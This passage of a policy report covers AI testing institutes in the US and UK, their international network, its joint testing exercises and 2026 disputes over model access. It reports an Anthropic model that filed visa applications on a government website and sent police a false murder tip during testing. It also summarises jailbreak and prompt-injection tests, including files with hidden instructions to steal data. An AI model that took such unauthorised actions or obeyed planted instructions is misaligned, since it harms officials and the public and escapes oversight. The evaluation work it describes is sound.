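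US CAISI has also published less. By 10 June the administration had reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

In the summer US CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the second of them with the UK institute. In the autumn it issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. According to NIST, it is also collecting comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to uplift studies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, therefore goes too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

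The public record since June therefore contains methods and results for named Chinese models, but apparently no new American reports on the leading American ones. This serves the public poorly, because the American models are more capable and more Americans use them. It also makes the remaining reports harder to trust, since readers who see only the weaknesses in Chinese models can't tell whether US CAISI is finding similar ones in American models.

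### The October task force

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

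Trump said the task force is meant to keep America in the lead while protecting and improving Americans' lives. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the period began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

The task force had to deal with a case within a week. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

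On 9 October the task force's leaders responded by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and take steps to prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text of the demand.

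In their statement, the leaders did not define an incident, cite a law or set a penalty. They referred to the companies' recent memorandum of understanding with the government, but that was part of a voluntary accord. A company that sells to the government or fears a sudden restriction on its models still has good reason to obey. But a smaller company can't tell from the statement whether it must report every strange action by an agent or only those that cause damage. The leaders also gave US CAISI no role, though its testers would be well placed to work out why a model had misbehaved.

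### Britain's measures of 12 October

The British government announced its own measures three days later. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) covers some of the same problems but gives the UK institute a specific job. The institute is working with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps Britain deal with cyberattacks, on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Officials think such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

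The government also said it would look at ways to identify and report near misses. These are worth collecting because they are usually more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. Aviation regulators have long learned from them. The American demand was that companies disclose "incidents" and repair harm, so a company might think it did not have to disclose a near miss.

The plan also included exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI. The Cabinet Office explicitly included the risk of autonomous systems evading human oversight. The government promised to support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

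Most of this was a promise to investigate, and the Cabinet Office left officials to work out the details with members of Parliament, technical experts and the operators of the services. The British approach was slower than the American demand, which took effect at once on unexplained authority, but it could produce legal duties that companies can read and contest. Later that month, ministers tabled their clause on inspecting AI companies, although the business secretary's opposition in December to a general AI law makes it uncertain how far they will go.

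### Does security bring lasting support?

An institute that protects a country from attack should have broader political support than one associated with a fashionable concern. The UK and US institutes have both outlasted the governments that created them. Trump kept the US institute even after cancelling Biden's executive order on AI, and a focus on security and competition probably made that easier.

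Money tells a less encouraging story for the United States. While Britain was increasing its institute's funding in October 2026, US CAISI was still "allocated $10 million per year", about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News. IFP, an American think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks related to AI readiness in the administration's AI Action Plan. On those figures, its budget would have to grow by a factor of:

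84 ÷ 15 = 5.6

IFP is arguing for funding, so its estimate may be too high, but even half that sum would be several times the present budget. ABC News reports that some people hope moving closer to Trump will bring US CAISI more prominence and money. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more support.

The security argument may not do this for US CAISI. If testing AI is mainly a matter of national security, a small civilian office in a measurement agency isn't the obvious place for it. The NSA already has classified intelligence and staff with clearance. Trump supported the security work in June but gave the most important decision to somebody else. The UK institute faces less competition because it has worked with the intelligence agencies since it was a taskforce.

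### Does it narrow the work?

The Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift in focus" from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security, such as protecting it from cyberattacks. Trump's order supports that reading, since the NSA director decides whether to designate a model based only on its hacking ability. Officials in both countries also gave up work on bias and discrimination, and the recent measures don't restore it.

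Loss of control is harder to exclude. Anthropic's model applied for visas without an enemy directing it and without needing to break into anything. A test of hacking skill could have missed this behaviour and rated the model harmless. The task force called the episode a national security matter, but it was a safety failure in the original sense. US CAISI's new advice on incidents during training and evaluation also deals with risks that can arise inside a developer's laboratory.

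Events have therefore widened the meaning of "security" in both countries. The British government has openly recognised this by including loss of control in its plans. The American government has so far reacted to incidents after they happen, and its threshold for early access still covers only one kind of danger. Adding tests for biological skill and for a tendency to take unauthorised actions to the NSA's benchmarks would close part of that gap, though the tendency is much harder to measure.

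### Who checks the testers?

The NSA has good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because developers could train their models on the answers if it published them. Even before the shift to security, NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

But the NSA's director now both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners, although a company that gets a powerful model early has an advantage over its competitors.

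The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. They could still catch a faulty benchmark, which no outsider can do now. NIST's task is easier, because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer.

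A security remit doesn't require as much secrecy as the US imposes. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 more than a year after it put "security" in its name, though it withheld details that would help an attacker. Other governments can use those findings to plan their defences and can compare them with their own tests. They can't do either with a classified American score unless the US government shares it.

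## How the international network works

The Network exists largely to help governments test the same things in the same way, because otherwise they can't compare their results. Its members are nine national institutes or offices and the European Commission, through its AI Office. They meet two or three times a year, run joint testing exercises and publish advice on testing methods. The Network has no power over its members. They have published far more about how to test models than about which models are dangerous.

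### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began with the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which ten countries and the EU signed on 21 May 2024. According to CSIS, the signatories wanted to speed up AI safety science, reach a common understanding of it, and make their institutes' work interoperable. But they set no specific goals and created no mechanism for working together. They only listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, sharing information, and developing evaluations jointly.

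In September 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that Kenya would be the last of the network's initial members. The other nine were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only member that had not signed at Seoul, while Germany and Italy were left out even though they had signed.

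The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK institute (UK AISI). India has an institute but was not a member, and Germany's had not yet started work.

The members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) calls it a "forum" for technical experts and sets four priorities. The members planned to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, build common best practices for testing, develop shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test, and help countries at every level of development take part. They might build the testing practices through joint exercises and by sharing results from their own evaluations.

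The wording of all four priorities lets members decline to act on them. Members would share research results "as appropriate", and they qualified the other three priorities similarly. They also agreed to act only in line with their existing mandates, so joining gave no institute a new task or power.

### How the members decide

The Network's founding texts are a statement of intent by governments and a mission statement by the heads of the institutes, who cannot bind their own parliaments. Neither text is a treaty. The mission statement provides for no voting rules, budget, secretariat, inspections or penalties, so a member that withholds a result or ignores the Network's advice breaks no rule.

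The members publish what they agree on and leave the rest open. For example, when they met in San Diego in December 2025, the participants could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question.

Individual members volunteer to lead specific jobs. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes Singapore as co-lead of the Network's testing and evaluation track. Britain has been the Network Coordinator since December 2025, and in 2026 it led the writing of guidance based on members' discussions. The coordinator can influence the agenda and the drafts, but apparently cannot settle disputes.

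This loose arrangement was quick to set up, and it survived a change of government in Washington. But the members can jointly publish only what the least willing of them will accept, and they depend on some members volunteering to do the work. CSIS warned before the first meeting that cooperation would take up staff time and perhaps money. So far a few members, Singapore above all, have been willing to take on much of that burden for the others.

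### Three joint testing exercises

| Exercise | First published | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (pilot) | November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, ability in 14 languages |
| Second | February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Third | July 2025 | Singapore and UK, one strand each | Not named | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |

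#### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to find out what happens when three institutes run the same test. They used public tests, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes knew these tests were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

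| Test | Singapore | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight problems, but the model scored 6.5 points lower in Singapore's test. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and set different limits on how much the model could write.

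If a model needs 300 words to solve a problem and the software stops it after 250, it never reaches the answer, and the software marks it wrong even if its reasoning was right. Correcting such differences raised Singapore's score by 6.3 percentage points without any change to the model.

The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, and their margins of error did not overlap. The British team had used different solved problems, which may explain the gap.

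On SQuAD 2.0, the scores differed because the teams had made different choices. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model replies "Paris in France", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/3:

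F1 = (2 × 1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible could double that score without improving its reading. The American team spent extra time writing detailed instructions for this test and had the model reason before answering. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 9.4 points lower. The Singaporean team also used basic instructions but added four examples.

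Neither score is wrong. The American one is a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, and the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would get. But someone who saw only the two numbers could easily think they came from different models. A gap like this could also hide or reverse the difference between two rival models, which matters when governments use scores to estimate how far one country's developers trail another's.

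The American team also ran MMMLU, a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it examples of reasoning only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. An institute with native speakers could test these languages better, and most of the Network's members could contribute to this work.

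#### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department also lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants, but not the United States. The leaders published a summary, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), on 10 February, in time for the Paris summit.

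*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages. Some were requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and others were jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts on the two models in English and the nine other languages. People at the institutes then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and a third model, the "judge", did the same.

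People accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and their safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's own tests, attacks that tried to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A Japanese official who relied on English-language tests of that model would badly underestimate this risk.

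The Japanese results also show how two institutes could report different scores for exactly the same answers. People and the judge both marked 400 answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable according to people | 319 (79.8%) | 370 (92.5%) |
| Acceptable according to the judge | 359 (89.8%) | 389 (97.3%) |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge accepted | 40 of 81 | 19 of 30 |

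An institute that used the automated judge would report that about 90% of Model 1's answers were acceptable, while one that used people would report 80%. The Japanese team thought the judge showed promise as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. But a screen is mainly meant to catch bad answers, and the judge missed 59 of the 111 bad answers, or 53%.

The judge often misjudged answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, sometimes treating the warning as enough to make the answer acceptable. For example, one model was asked in French how to remove a security tag from a shirt. It warned that this could be illegal and then described three ways to do it.

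People also disagreed with one another. When the models gave similar accounts in English and French of how someone might disable copyright protection, the English annotator found the account too vague to act on, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they looked at the same answer again. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences between English and other languages to the answers rather than to the people marking them.

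Laws differ as well. One prompt asked for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether the model would break copyright. But the Canadian annotator pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so supplying the poem there would not have broken copyright.

Poor language skills could make a model look safer than it was. Some Telugu answers were unreadable or irrelevant, and annotators often marked them harmless because they contained no harmful content. Improving such a model's Telugu could therefore lower its safety score.

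Most results came from a single run, and some languages had only one annotator. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. If so, the true disagreement between people and the judge was greater than measured.

#### Agents

The third exercise, on agents, came out on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The same nine members took part, again without the United States.

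In the strand led by Singapore, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third kind, the request was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

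*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other, far below the scores in the second exercise. Agents may well be harder to make safe than chatbots, but the scoring also changed. An agent now failed a harmless task if it could not use the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. Incompetence, which could raise a model's score in the second exercise, could therefore lower it in the third. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task, which would reduce the confusion.

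Translation again caused errors that could make an agent look incapable. For example, a tool could fail if translators changed a person's name in the task but not in the matching tool. A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. The judges' verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the judge and language. The organisers had moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet this time, which may have made the annotators more independent.

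Britain led the other strand, on hacking. It worked with Australia and the AI Office to run two open models on 119 tasks, changing one setting at a time. The United States did not take part, but the testers used US CAISI's version of one of the two task sets.

To their surprise, most settings made little difference. On the harder tasks, one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures, but doubling the limit hardly helped. In the UK institute's later tests, however, the limits did matter, so a common standard based on the 2025 result would soon have led testers to underestimate new models.

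Some members have continued this work in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) evaluated how agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them. The third exercise had shown that agents struggled to recognise which information was sensitive.

### The new name

US CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The members confirmed there that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's 9 December announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the speed of AI development. The British and American institutes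 had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

The new name describes the Network's work fairly well, because the participants in all three exercises cared more about improving their methods than about the models' scores. But the members originally also wanted to suggest ways of reducing the risks of AI, and the name covers only the first step towards that.

Measurement also suits a group whose members have different aims. Narayan, the British AI minister, said the Network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American agency takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Two governments with these aims can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error, because that agreement doesn't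 commit either of them to regulate.

### What the members agreed in 2026

On 13 February 2026, the members published eight points of consensus and five open questions from the San Diego talks. Some of the consensus points are hard to disagree with, such as the need for clear objectives and for headline findings that non-specialists can understand. The members also agreed that testers should check the quality of their work and consider different languages and cultures.

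Other points would change the way many testers work. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, and state that purpose in their report. They should describe each evaluation separately, including what they did to bring out the model's abilities, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. They should also estimate their uncertainty. Readers of such a report on the pilot would know why the British and American reading scores were so far apart.

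NIST says the consensus reflects much of US CAISI's work, including its draft guide to automated testing. The United States can therefore influence how other countries test models even while it publishes little about the leading American ones.

#### The first best-practice document

After San Diego, the members planned to continue their talks at the India AI Impact Summit. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside another research conference, ICML. By then the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had finished *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test other developers' models, and especially for new ones that want to use existing tests.

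Its most specific advice is to divide the test questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score, to be used only once. Otherwise the evaluator may choose prompts that happen to suit the questions in the final set, and the score will be too high.

With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for exploring, 72 for adjusting and 24 for the final score. Each final question would then be worth:

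100 ÷ 24 = 4.2 percentage points

That is too coarse to distinguish two models of similar ability. The members acknowledge that the proportions are only a rule of thumb and that an evaluator with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for adjustment.

Much of the other advice addresses faults that the exercises exposed. Evaluators should try a small run before the full one and read the model's actual answers, which could have revealed the faulty answer extraction in the pilot. They should compare an automated judge with human graders on a representative sample, which would have shown how many bad answers the judge missed in Japanese. They should also keep complete logs, look for cheating, and report any sign that the model knew it was being tested.

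The document is most useful for tests with fixed questions. The members left out red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, and they refer readers elsewhere for much of the detail on testing agents. National institutes depend most on these methods when they assess a frontier model for dangerous abilities. A company choosing a customer-service chatbot could use much of the advice, but it isn't enough for a government that wants to know whether an agent could attack a hospital.

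#### The open questions

By July, individual members had published their own answers to three of the five questions left open in February, according to UK AISI. These are not joint positions of the network. Singapore wrote about how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and settings, instead of just the model. Canada argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as data on weapons or jailbreak details. France advised evaluators with little money or time to start from the decision their results will inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones.

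The other two questions were how flexible report templates should be and whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how what they measure could lead to real harm. The second question matters more because, without such a theory, an evaluator can report that an AI model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks but cannot say whether that ability endangers hospitals.

The members planned to work next on best practices for common problems, especially those involving agents. The Seoul meeting appears to be their most recent.

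### Results against the mission

The members have made the most progress on shared methods. They have exchanged code, found each other's mistakes, published advice that anyone can use, and put the test questions from the second exercise online. The theory of public goods predicts that governments will underfund this kind of work, so a group that gets several of them to do it is useful even without formal powers.

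The Network's members have also partly delivered on their promise to include more countries. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and checked the models' answers in Kiswahili. Canada did the same checks in Farsi and Telugu, languages that developers often neglect. But the Network added no members in the 20 months after the San Francisco meeting.

The network has published much less about its results. The report on the second exercise names the two models but does not say which got which score, and the report on the third does not name its models. A minister therefore cannot use either report to decide which model is safer. Members may share more in private, but the most informative joint result of 2026, the assessment of Kimi K3, came from Britain and the United States alone.

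Common standards are further off because the best-practice document is voluntary and addressed mainly to other evaluators. A fair test of its influence is whether the institutes follow it in their own reports. The Kimi K3 assessment was encouraging because the testers explained that limited access had made their estimate less certain.

The largest gap is in how to interpret test results. In 2024 the members planned to develop shared approaches to this, but in 2026 they explicitly left it out of their best-practice document. Two institutes that follow the document's advice should get more similar scores when they test the same model, but they could still disagree about whether it is too dangerous to release.

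## Where international coordination breaks down

The Network's members have made progress on how to test models, but an institute can't test a model it can't get. The UK institute had this problem in September 2026, when the White House asked two companies to wait before giving it access and at least one of them did. In April, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. No member had left the Network or broken one of its rules.

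### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with extra safeguards that block some dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a set of American organisations. British testers could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer and try to break its safeguards. But they couldn't rely on it to measure how well the underlying model attacks a network, because the safeguards might block the attempt.

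Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute when releasing a model. In the same week, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so the institute had not lost all pre-release access to models.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had met Donald Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 that same day, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI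 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the request as the institute's second blow in a month.

#### The reasons each side gave

A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Trump objected more broadly, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

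The security reason is partly valid, because a government can use a new model to look for holes in its own networks and would want to fix them before more people learned what the model could do. But British testers are unlikely to misuse a model, and if they run it on the developer's servers, they never hold a copy that someone could steal. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, thinks the companies are the weak point. He told The Guardian that they could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

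The developers' nationality is not a security reason, and "globalist" is an odd description of a directorate of the British government. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra also seem to contradict the claim that this had always been the policy, unless American testers had finished testing that model first.

British officials were careful in their public comments. After the first news about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AI's risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic. In *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, Koopman (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model but said it kept "strong relationships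 with all frontier AI developers". The institute depends on developers' goodwill, so it has little to gain from complaining publicly.

#### Why going second matters

The White House asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, but a delay can have much the same effect on a test that has to finish before release. Suppose a developer has 35 days between finishing a model and releasing it. American agencies take 30 days, the most that Trump's June order allows for, and the UK institute needs 14. If the British have to wait, they get:

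35 − 30 = 5 days

If both governments start at the same time, the British finish on day 14 and the developer has another 21 days to fix what they found. The Americans lose only the privilege of seeing the model first. Having the British go second would do less harm if the developer postponed the release until they had finished, but developers are competing with one another and nobody can require them to wait.

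#### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that the UK institute would regain access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied privately.

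The gap in testing was longer than those 17 days. Mythos 5.1 had been out since 1 September, so American organisations had been able to use it for 40 days by the time of the reversal. Any dangerous ability the British might have found in it was already available to those users.

The reversal also left the terms of access unclear. Neither the White House nor the two companies responded immediately when Reuters asked about the Telegraph's story, according to The Straits Times, so outsiders could not tell whether American agencies would still test first or how long they could take. The reported change applied to Britain, so institutes in Japan, France or Germany could not assume they would get the same treatment. A decision that a minister won by private persuasion can also be reversed when that minister changes jobs or the White House loses patience.

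The two governments still disagreed about the larger question of whether companies could be left to regulate themselves. Narayan was preparing a speech arguing that they could not, while Trump was promoting a voluntary agreement under which American developers would largely regulate themselves.

### Why the same failures recur

#### The models belong to a few companies in two countries

A British or Japanese institute needs permission from both the developer and the US government to test an unreleased American model. For the first two years, most people could ignore the second requirement because the US government rarely withheld permission.

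In June 2026 the US imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The Department of Commerce worried that people could get around the models' safeguards. Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

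By July, officials were reportedly approving the lists of organisations that could use the companies' most capable cyber models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that sources who spoke to CNBC disagreed. The September request therefore extended a practice the administration had already applied to private users. It surprised people mainly because the UK institute belonged to a close ally.

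China could do the same with its own developers. This has worried few people so far, because the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If Beijing decided those models were too valuable or dangerous to publish, foreign institutes would lose access to the second-largest group of frontier developers as well.

#### Results are secret

Commercial and security secrecy limit what an institute that cannot test a model can learn from one that can. Developers share trade secrets with one institute on the understanding that it will not pass them on, and governments classify results that could help an attacker.

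When American officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies on 4 August to discuss the US review process, they had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The Department of Commerce announced its testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft in May, but the details later disappeared from its website, according to Rozen, Acharya and Shakil in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

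This kind of secrecy leaves allies without information they need. If the Americans found in June that Fable 5's safeguards were easy to defeat, every country where people used the model needed to know how serious the fault was. Cutting off foreign users reduced the danger for a while, but it gave foreign governments no information about what to look for when access returned.

#### Testers and regulators have different duties

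If the UK institute found a serious flaw in a model on sale in Europe, its staff would probably want to warn the EU AI Office, a fellow member of the Network. But the AI Office can fine developers, so the developer may refuse to let the institute share the finding.

European access to Mythos is consistent with this worry. European governments were seeking access to such models for their own security tests by mid-May, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU body to get Mythos 5 and began testing it in early September after months of talks. ENISA gives advice and doesn't enforce the AI Act. Choosing ENISA may simply reflect the model's hacking ability, but it also kept the model away from the officials who can fine its developer. ENISA still did not get Mythos 5.1, The Next Web reported.

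#### Governments change course

An institute can plan around a strict policy more easily than around one that keeps changing. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, suggested safety reviews for AI like those for new drugs, and his colleagues had to retract the idea. The administration restricted foreign access in June and later restored it. In September it asked developers to withhold models from Britain, then relented in October. A partner that had hired testers or booked computing time based on any of these positions would have wasted money.

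The Paris summit of February 2025 is an earlier example. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain, which founded the first institutes, refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

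The Americans feared that international agreements would lead to too many rules, while the British thought this one said too little about the gravest risks. Because these complaints are nearly opposite, the joint refusal should not be read as the start of a joint policy. It was still a change from Bletchley, where both governments had signed a declaration alongside China only 15 months earlier.

Technical cooperation continued despite the refusal in Paris. The Network published the results of its second joint testing exercise on the first day of the summit, and US CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December. Scientists can keep comparing test methods while their ministers argue over a declaration, but not when the argument is about the model itself. The request in September 2026 therefore did more immediate damage than the refusal.

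### Who is outside

The Network's ten members include the EU, so they represent far more than ten countries. Even so, they cover a small part of the world's population. Counting France only once, as part of the EU, the members have about 1.17 billion people out of 8.2 billion:

1.17 ÷ 8.2 = 0.14, or 14%

India and China together have about 35% of the world's population. India has an institute and has hosted a summit, but it was still not a member of the Network in July 2026. Admitting it would more than double the number of people the Network represents, and its languages would be useful for testing safeguards. India's absence is harder to justify than China's, because India has friendly relations with every member and no frontier laboratory whose secrets are a concern.

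#### The argument over China

China has become less involved in this cooperation since 2023. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not attend the session on testing. It took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Chinese association that acts as a counterpart to the institutes was set up partly to talk to them, but China has never been a member of the Network.

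The strongest reason to include China in the Network is that anyone can download Chinese open-weight models. The best of these models are only months behind the closed American models at hacking, and the institutes have no agreement with the companies that build them. Excluding China also keeps little from it, because Chinese researchers can already read everything the Network publishes.

The case against admitting China is partly that members speak more freely when they trust one another. A detailed test of whether a model can attack a power grid may show an adversary how to attack one, and a developer that sees the questions can train its model to pass. The Trump administration wants to use the Network to counter authoritarian influence, so the United States might leave if China joined. The Network would then gain one country with frontier developers but lose another. China's association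 would also bring fewer testers than its name suggests, since it has no large central staff.

These objections apply to confidential material, but most of what the Network has produced is not confidential. Members could discuss margins of error, or ways to report an accident, with Chinese scientists without revealing anything confidential. They would still have to keep tests for weapons and cyberattacks to a smaller group.

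The United States and China already have some contact on AI. Their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Seoul, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined American and European companies in promising to assess severe risks before deploying a model. Scientists from both countries have met privately, including in Venice. Axios reported that AI was likely to be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. None of these contacts gives a foreign institute early access to a Chinese model, but they give officials someone to call if an AI accident in one country affects another.

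The institutes may be able to test Chinese models earlier without admitting China to any international group. Moonshot AI left 11 days between launching Kimi K3 on its own service and the planned release of the weights, and the UK institute and US CAISI published their assessment during that time. If Chinese companies waited 30 days before releasing weights, outside testers would have nearly three times as long to find problems while the company could still decide to withhold them. The companies would lose some goodwill from developers who want the weights, so a voluntary delay is more likely if their closest competitors agree to it too.

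#### Poorer countries

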